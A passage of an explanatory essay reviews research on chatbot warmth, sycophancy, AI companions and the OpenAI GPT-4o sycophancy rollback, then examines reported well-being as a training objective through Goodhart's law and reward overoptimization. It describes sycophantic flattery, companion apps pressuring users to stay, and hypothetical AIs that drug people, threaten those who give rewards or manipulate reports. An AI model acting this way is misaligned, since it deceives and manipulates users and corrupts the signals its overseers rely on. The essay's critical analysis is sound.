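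Warm models also left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so even a benefit as large as the one from leaving Facebook is unlikely. However, everyone in this trial talked to a chatbot, so the result shows only that warm ones were no better for health than cold ones.

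People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had only one conversation. Relative to these people, the politics group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations did no direct harm but lacked the benefit of the political ones, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

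Warmth made the models more appealing only up to a point. Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship were highest at a *λ* of 0.5 and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a *λ* of about 0.28. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be fairly close to the most appealing level.

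At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This was the only test of attachment that did not rely on what people said about their feelings. Another complication is that participants were, on average, no more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model. They were also the most likely to feel worse afterwards. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but this is again a comparison between the two trials.

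Finally, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as Robinson and Berridge would expect in addiction. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of the week, and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In 63% of participants the two moved together, usually upwards. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23%, which is fewer than would be expected if the two were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown this pattern by chance.

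The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. It is still uncertain whether the people who showed it wanted the chatbot in Robinson and Berridge's sense, because the study fixed the number of conversations, so nobody could show wanting by having more.

### Personal advice

Warm chatbots were no more helpful than cold ones, but both might still do people good by giving useful advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 UK adults. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

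Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 60% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had been thinking about their problems. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Giving the model personal information about the user led to slightly higher well-being at follow-up than withholding it, but no higher than in the hobby group.

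People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not. This is only a correlation, because people chose whether to follow it. Those who were already prepared to change something may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better. The same pattern appeared among people who had talked about hobbies, which makes it less likely that good advice about their problems explains the difference.

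The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than none. It also tested only one conversation, and few human advisers could raise someone's well-being for weeks with a 20-minute talk.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Good advisers sometimes have to disagree with people. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases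 on average.

Approval is a weaker signal that someone is right when people who are wrong often get it too. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of being right, and a friend would take their side 90% of the time if they were right and 20% of the time if they were wrong. The friend's support raises the chance that they are right to about 82%. If a chatbot also takes their side 90% of the time when they are right, but 51% of the time when they are wrong, its support raises the chance only to about 64%, though it may feel just as good.

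Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose actions it endorsed became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the source less when told it was an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

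These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so disapproval may account for some of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

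People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and the difference grew during the trial. But the sycophantic version improved their emotional well-being no more than the other versions did. It also left them slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent just as much time with other people.

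Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. That standard would be another moving benchmark, like the one in Rayo and Becker's model. They report that social satisfaction was lower where the chatbot came closer to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Although the trial was randomised, this link is a correlation, so something else could explain it. The comparison is also only between chatbots, because the group without one did not answer the weekly questions about social satisfaction.

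In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the same preference on a much larger scale. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Three days after completing the update, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

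OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement about the withdrawal, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, given how people rated agreeable replies in the experiments. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its assessment an early one, so it is unclear how much the buttons contributed.

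Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. The testers' unease was the better guide. Like Railton's defence lawyer, they had long experience with similar cases.

Users' feelings were still useful, since their feedback after the release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days. The rating someone gives seconds after a flattering reply may be a poor guide to what they will think of the chatbot after a weekend.

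### Companions and loneliness

Some companies design chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Replika, one of the best known, has about 2.5 million users. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people become attached to these companions in the sense psychologists use for children and parents. They want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other objects of attachment rarely have together. Like a pet, a companion is always available, but it can also discuss a bad day at work, and it is less likely than a friend to be busy or critical.

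This is close to calling AI companions supernormal stimuli, which produce a stronger response than the natural stimulus does. The evidence De Freitas reviews does not show such a response. Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but not closer than to a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, but less than the loss of a pet. These users had also chosen to use Replika, and some may have had few close friends to begin with.

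De Freitas also proposes that AI companions exploit people's urge to look after others. An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them pressured people emotionally when they tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages made people stay longer, but someone who stays out of guilt may not be enjoying the conversation.

The best evidence of a benefit concerns loneliness. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, mainly because they felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, so the companion seems to ease loneliness temporarily without curing it. A hedonist would still count that temporary relief as a benefit.

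De Freitas describes two longer studies with mixed results. In one, students who had a wellness chatbot for six weeks became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. In the other, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. That would be an enormous benefit if they are right, but the survey can't show what would have happened without the app.

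Self-selection also weakens many reports of harm. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched 248,830 Reddit posts for accounts of AI companions and looked for signs of addiction in them. Posts about companions that acted as romantic partners often described using them to change one's mood. Disruption to daily life was more common in posts about coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). However, people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for a coach, and people with dramatic experiences may be more likely to post.

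### Misfiring feelings or fading novelty

Fading novelty can explain part of the results of the four-week trial, in which the warm models became less engaging and did less for people's mood over time. But it can't explain why the cold models became more engaging over the same weeks. Each participant used only one version, so they may have come to judge each conversation by what they were used to. People using a warm model would then come to expect warmth, and people using a cold one would stop minding its coldness. Participants might instead have learned to get more out of the cold models, but then they should also have found those models increasingly helpful, and helpfulness ratings stayed fairly stable.

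Participants' feeling of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week in the trial by Kirk and colleagues but rose in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The two trials used different models and questions, and half of the participants in the Kirk trial were debating politics.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot had this information, but everyone used a chatbot on all five days. The changes over time so have no comparison group, and could partly reflect people getting used to the questions.

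The clearest case of a misfiring feeling in these trials is the false impression of being remembered. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, half of the participants used a model that kept no record of earlier conversations. Within this half, people given a warm model had a stronger impression that it remembered them, by about 13 points out of 100. The researchers assigned warmth at random, so it must have caused the difference. Friendliness in people is often a fair sign that they know and remember us, but in these models it reflected only the value of *λ*.

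Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. This may be a similar error, since that chatbot also started afresh each time. But they may have been right if they meant only that its replies suited what they had just typed.

Even a clear error of this kind may be learned rather than evolved. People can learn from friendships that warm people tend to remember them, and that lesson would mislead them about a chatbot just as an evolved response would. If the error is learned, it should weaken in people who use chatbots for years and keep discovering that the chatbot has forgotten things. An evolved response might change much more slowly, but trials that last a few weeks can't show the difference.

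## Reported well-being as an objective for AI

Because training AI systems to win approval can produce flattering chatbots, an obvious alternative is to train them to make people happy. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines and make human happiness their basic motive, by reinforcing whatever behaviour caused it. Hibbard preferred this to a list of laws, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He also warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average.

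Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a machine could satisfy its motive without improving anyone's life. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an early version, in which an imaginary drug called "euphoride" would satisfy the motive, and so would vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. The plan would seem to work until the machine was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. In a later version, the machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

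Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it imagines a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the machine could see every difference between the two and still count both as smiles, much as people say that the Mona Lisa is smiling although she is only paint. Suppose that its trainers show it pictures of smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. The category "smiling person" fits these examples perfectly, but so does "anything shaped like a smile".

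Progress in AI has made this mistake less likely. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and a current chatbot would presumably not mistake a galaxy full of smiley faces for one full of happy people. But better recognition does not answer Yudkowsky's further objection that a machine that counted only real human smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepted a version of this objection, that the 2001 plan might lead AI systems to alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

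### Three gaps

The mannequins and the drug illustrate different weaknesses. Mannequins feel nothing, so a world of smiling mannequins is worthless on every theory of well-being. People on euphoride would feel wonderful, and their smiles would be accurate. If anything is wrong, it is that their lives contain little besides this feeling, and a hedonist could deny that this matters as long as the pleasure lasts.

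If we count a smile as an unspoken report, an AI that maximises reported well-being can exploit three gaps.

- **Between what is good and what people feel.** The drug exploits this gap. So would an AI that kept people ignorant of how well others live, if happiness depends on a moving benchmark as in Rayo and Becker's model.
- **Between what people feel and what they report.** An AI could ask how people are just after giving them good news, or make them afraid to complain. Hibbard cites the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's suggestion that an advanced AI might threaten the people who give it rewards.
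- **Between today's report and a later one.** Someone may give a piece of advice full marks and later wish that they had not acted on it.

Even without malice, an AI that searches for whatever raises reported well-being will find these methods if they are easier than improving people's lives.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. A simple model shows how much is lost when the target is a report. Suppose that an AI compares many plans and correctly predicts the report that each would produce. Each report is the sum of the good that the plan does and an error. The good and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula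 for this case. Measured from their averages,

expected good = report × Var(good) / [Var(good) + Var(error)].

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the good's share of the total variance. If the good and the error are equally spread out, the fraction is one half, so a plan whose report is 4 points above average probably does about 2 points more good than average. If the error's standard deviation is three times the good's, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, and the same report indicates only 0.4 points more good than average.

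The next table shows the average result when the AI picks the plan with the highest report. The good has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scale has no upper limit.

| Plans compared | Standard deviation of the error | Report above average | Good above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

When the error triples, the apparent success more than doubles but the real benefit falls by more than half, so someone who saw only the reports would choose the worse system.

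*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because one can discount a high score to allow for the error in it. However, if every plan has the same amount of error, the discount lowers all the estimates without changing which plan ranks first. The discount changes the choice only if the AI knows that some reports, such as those from people who have taken euphoride, are less reliable than others.

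More optimisation still helps in this model, since the plan with the highest report out of 1,000 does more good on average than the plan with the highest report out of 10. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign". Among the very highest reports, the report and the good are almost uncorrelated, but the expected good keeps rising. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed and on how they are related to the good.

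Extreme errors are very rare if errors follow a normal distribution, as height roughly does, but much more common if the distribution has a heavy tail, as wealth does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error in the reports follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the good itself, then among the plans with the highest reports, those with higher reports tend to do *less* good. Drugging a whole population could cause an error of this kind. Hardly any of the plans people normally consider would involve it, but it could produce reports far above all the others.

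The errors may also be largest where a plan does most harm. A drug that makes people report bliss might also make them neglect their children. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for such a connection by adding the covariance, *c*, which is negative when large errors tend to go with little good. The fraction becomes

[Var(good) + *c*] / [Var(good) + Var(error) + 2*c*].

If the good has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 3, and their covariance is −2, the expected change in the good for each extra point in the report is (1 − 2)/(1 + 9 − 4), a loss of a sixth of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out in their benign result by assuming that the good varies more than the error does.

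Experiments on AI training suggest that the simplest model, which assumes independent, normally distributed errors, is too optimistic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares an imperfect score for an AI's answers with a "gold" score that stands in for the truth. Under the simplest model, the gold score should always rise with the imperfect one. In the experiments it did not always rise, so the errors cannot have been both independent and normally distributed.

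### Why a powerful AI enlarges the error

The size of the error depends on which plans are available. When a council chooses between a new clinic and a faster bus route, people know roughly what each would be like, so their reports have a fair chance of reflecting the benefits. An AI that can design drugs, companions and entertainments adds plans that affect feelings in ways nobody has experienced. Some of these may do a great deal of good, but it is probably easier to make people say "ten out of ten" than to make their lives that good. The new plans are therefore likely to increase the spread of the errors more than the spread of the good. In the calculation, this moves the error from 1 towards 3.

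As in evolutionary mismatch, people respond to cues that no longer accompany the good things they used to go with. A changed environment breaks this connection by accident, whereas an AI that maximises reported well-being searches for ways to raise the reports, including ways that don't make people better off.

The AI can also change the people who give the reports. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss recommendation systems whose suggestions change what users do, and therefore the data the systems learn from. This effect becomes stronger as a system gains power over its surroundings. They argue that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation. The mathematics alone does not establish that harm is the normal outcome, because the result depends on the shape of the errors, which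 nobody has measured for reports of well-being. But not knowing the shape is a good reason to stop optimising early when a mistake could be irreversible.

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) built an early simulation of such a process. A simulated person with five needs wanders around a grid. The needs come from psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). The person always attends to the lowest unmet need, and met needs slowly return. Squares differ in how attractive they are and how quickly they satisfy a need. In a supportive grid, the most attractive squares are also the ones that satisfy needs fastest.

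Lehman then added squares that were very attractive but met the need for belonging slowly, to represent products such as social media. The person spent longer on these squares and had less time for esteem and self-actualisation. Engagement rose, while the average number of needs met fell.

In a second experiment, a program could change the number of belonging squares, their attractiveness and their speed, starting from the supportive grid. When Lehman set it to maximise the needs met, engagement rose too. When he set it to maximise engagement, engagement and the number of needs met both rose at first. Then the program switched to many attractive but slow squares, which held the person's attention even better, and the number of needs met fell. Anyone who had checked only the early results would have concluded that engagement was a good measure of flourishing.

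The simulation illustrates the process but is not evidence of how common it is. Lehman accepts that the results follow from the assumptions, including that the person never learns that the attractive squares are disappointing. The program also maximised engagement rather than reported well-being. A real person might keep using an app and still say in a survey that it makes them lonely, so an AI that maximised reported well-being might do less harm than Lehman's program.

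### The case for using reports

People know things about their own lives that nobody else does. An official might classify a retired nurse in a one-room flat as poor and isolated, although she chose the flat for its garden and talks to her sister every evening. Her own account of how her life is going can include these facts. Hibbard defends people's own judgements partly on these grounds. A supposedly objective measure would rest on rules and on other people's opinions, which can be ambiguous or corrupt.

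The alternatives to reported well-being are also flawed. People feel slightly better after being paid to leave Facebook, so engagement is a poor guide. Income can rise for decades with little change in reported happiness. Experts can consider someone's long-term health more carefully than that person does, but they may mistake their own idea of a good life for everyone's. Any of these measures would become less reliable if an AI optimized for it, and none lets people object as easily as self-reports do.

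People's knowledge of themselves has limits too. Hibbard describes an experiment in which researchers asked people which of two photos they preferred, and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many explained why they had chosen it. If people can invent reasons for a choice they never made, an AI may be able to persuade them that they wanted whatever it gave them.

Reported well-being is safest as an objective when it is optimised weakly. A council that surveys residents about ten park designs may choose a slightly worse one because of errors in the survey, but it is unlikely to choose a disastrous one, because all ten are ordinary parks. An AI could limit its optimisation by choosing at random from a set of actions in which large errors are known to be rare, an approach that *Embedded Agency* discusses. For example, it might choose at random from the best-rated tenth of the plans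 that people would normally consider. If 1 in 1,000 of the full set of plans is disastrous, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 100, even if every disastrous plan is rated highly.

A risk of 1 in 100 is still too high for decisions that affect millions of people. Weak optimisation can also add up. If a company slightly adjusts a chatbot every month and keeps the changes that users rate more highly, within a few years it could unintentionally have carried out a thorough search for whatever raises ratings.

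### Changing who reports, and when

Hibbard's own solution, proposed in 2014, was to have today's people judge possible futures. The AI builds a detailed model of each living person, shows the modelled person a simulation of a possible future, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores, giving extra weight to raising low ones. Because the models reflect people as they are now, the AI gains nothing by drugging them or altering their brains later. It also gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please, because the list of judges is fixed for each decision. Letting unhappy people die doesn't help either, because a dead person's score counts as zero.

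This narrows the gap between what is good and what people feel, since someone who is not on euphoride can give a drugged population a low score. It also removes the incentive to tamper with later reports. But the judges see the future without living in it, so they may misjudge how it would feel, as people apparently do when they imagine that moving to California would make them much happier. Values also change, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world by outdated ones, just as nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The AI would therefore have to update its models regularly. It would still have no incentive to make people easier to please, though it might change them as a side effect of other plans.

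*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and relies on what people say later. It proposes that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Companies could ask users days or weeks afterwards whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards their goals. In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the facts. Rating each answer separately would never reveal this.

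Delayed reports directly narrow the gap between what people say today and what they say later. They help less with the other two gaps, because a later report can also be insincere or express a feeling that has little to do with how well the person's life is going. The delay also gives the AI weeks to influence the person before they answer. Someone whose chatbot has gradually replaced their friends may by then expect less of friendship and regret nothing. People also can't easily regret missing an opportunity they never heard of, so an AI could keep regret low by never mentioning ambitious options.

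Delayed reports are also too few and too slow to guide most training, so Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. Its predictions would be a new proxy, and a chatbot trained on them might find replies that raise the predicted outcome without improving the real one.

### Changing what counts

Other proposals aim at more than feelings. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that actively support human flourishing. It would let individuals and communities decide for themselves what the AI should help them achieve, rather than set a single definition of flourishing.

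Having an AI help people achieve aims they choose can narrow the gap between what is good and what people feel, because someone can ask for help finishing a degree or repairing a friendship even if it will be unpleasant. This approach fits desire theories of well-being especially well. But the AI still has to judge whether it is succeeding, and if it does so by asking the user, the gap between feelings and reports remains. A persuasive AI could also steer people towards aims that are easy to satisfy.

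*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. It would combine people's reports with records of behaviour, administrative data and information about people's surroundings. This helps most when people's reports don't match their feelings. If people say they have never been better but are missing work and seeing no one, the other measures should show that something is wrong.

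The model used above for Goodhart's law shows when extra measures help. Suppose nine measures of the same good each have an error with three times the standard deviation of the good. If the errors are independent, averaging the measures divides the variance of the error by nine, and the good's share of the variance in the score rises from one tenth to one half. But if all the errors have the same cause, averaging does not reduce them. For example, a drug that made people cheerful, obedient and punctual might improve survey answers, employment records and crime figures together.

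Averages can also hide losses, since a large rise in income could offset a collapse in friendships. Ruan and colleagues therefore want safeguards so that gains of one kind can't compensate for unacceptable losses of another. They intend their framework to help institutions judge whether an AI system has done more good than its costs and risks justify, and do not offer their measures as a ready-made objective for an AI to maximise. They have not yet tested the framework in a field trial. Restricting its use in this way is sensible, because a measure is more likely to remain accurate if the AI is not trying to raise it.

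OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It does not make reported happiness the objective. Within boundaries OpenAI sets, models should be honest and serve what people value, and they should usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

This gives a model less reason to produce pleasant feelings for their own sake, and honesty rules out some of the easiest ways to do so, which narrows the gap between what is good and what people feel. But an instruction is also a kind of report about what someone wants now, and it can come from a craving as easily as from a considered plan. When people ask for things they will regret, their reports today will still differ from their later ones. A model that looks beyond the instruction has to judge what the person values.

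Training a system on a perfect objective would not guarantee that the system pursues it. Maier and colleagues point out that training data is limited, so a model may learn something that only correlated with success during training. They mention image-recognition systems that learned to associate insects with leaves and then failed to recognise insects against other backgrounds. A chatbot trained to reduce regret among people with minor worries might learn a calm, reassuring manner that would be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

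### Paternalism

An AI that aims at people's long-term good will sometimes have to disagree with what they want. Critics call this paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own benefit. Lehman adds that making your own decisions and overcoming difficulties may be part of flourishing, so an AI that removed every difficulty could damage the long-term good it was trying to promote.

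Anderson and colleagues' answer relies mainly on consent. Users would choose whether the AI acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the AI disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues also rely on consent, distinguishing guidance that people have authorised from goals that experts impose on them.

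These answers conflict when a person wants different things at different times. Suppose a man asks his AI on Sunday to help him stop smoking, and at midnight on Wednesday tells it to order cigarettes. If he can overrule Sunday's request immediately, the AI will help him act on his craving. If the AI holds him to that request, it is refusing a direct instruction from an adult. Laukkonen and colleagues seem to favour Sunday's request, since they want AI to help people act on their higher-order goals, whereas Anderson and colleagues insist that the user can always change the goal or the mode. As a compromise, he could agree in advance that changes take effect the next morning. He would keep the final say, but he would have to want the cigarettes for longer than a craving usually lasts.

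OpenAI's approach is less open to the charge in ordinary cases because it starts from what people ask for. But the company still sets the boundaries, and users who disagree with them have no vote. Ruan and colleagues call for a democratic choice of what to measure, which gives people more say as a group but less as individuals. An AI at work could promote spiritual well-being to someone with no interest in it because most people had voted for it. Hibbard's proposal has the same problem because it combines everyone's scores, and he acknowledges that a majority could use it to oppress a minority.

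Paternalism's main danger, that someone else shapes people's lives without their agreement, is already present in current AI systems. A chatbot trained on approval influences its users, and hardly any of them chose that objective. Asking them to choose would be an improvement, but Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings, labels and screen design would still steer the choice, and they want auditors to examine these as well. Such audits would matter a great deal if most people never changed the default.
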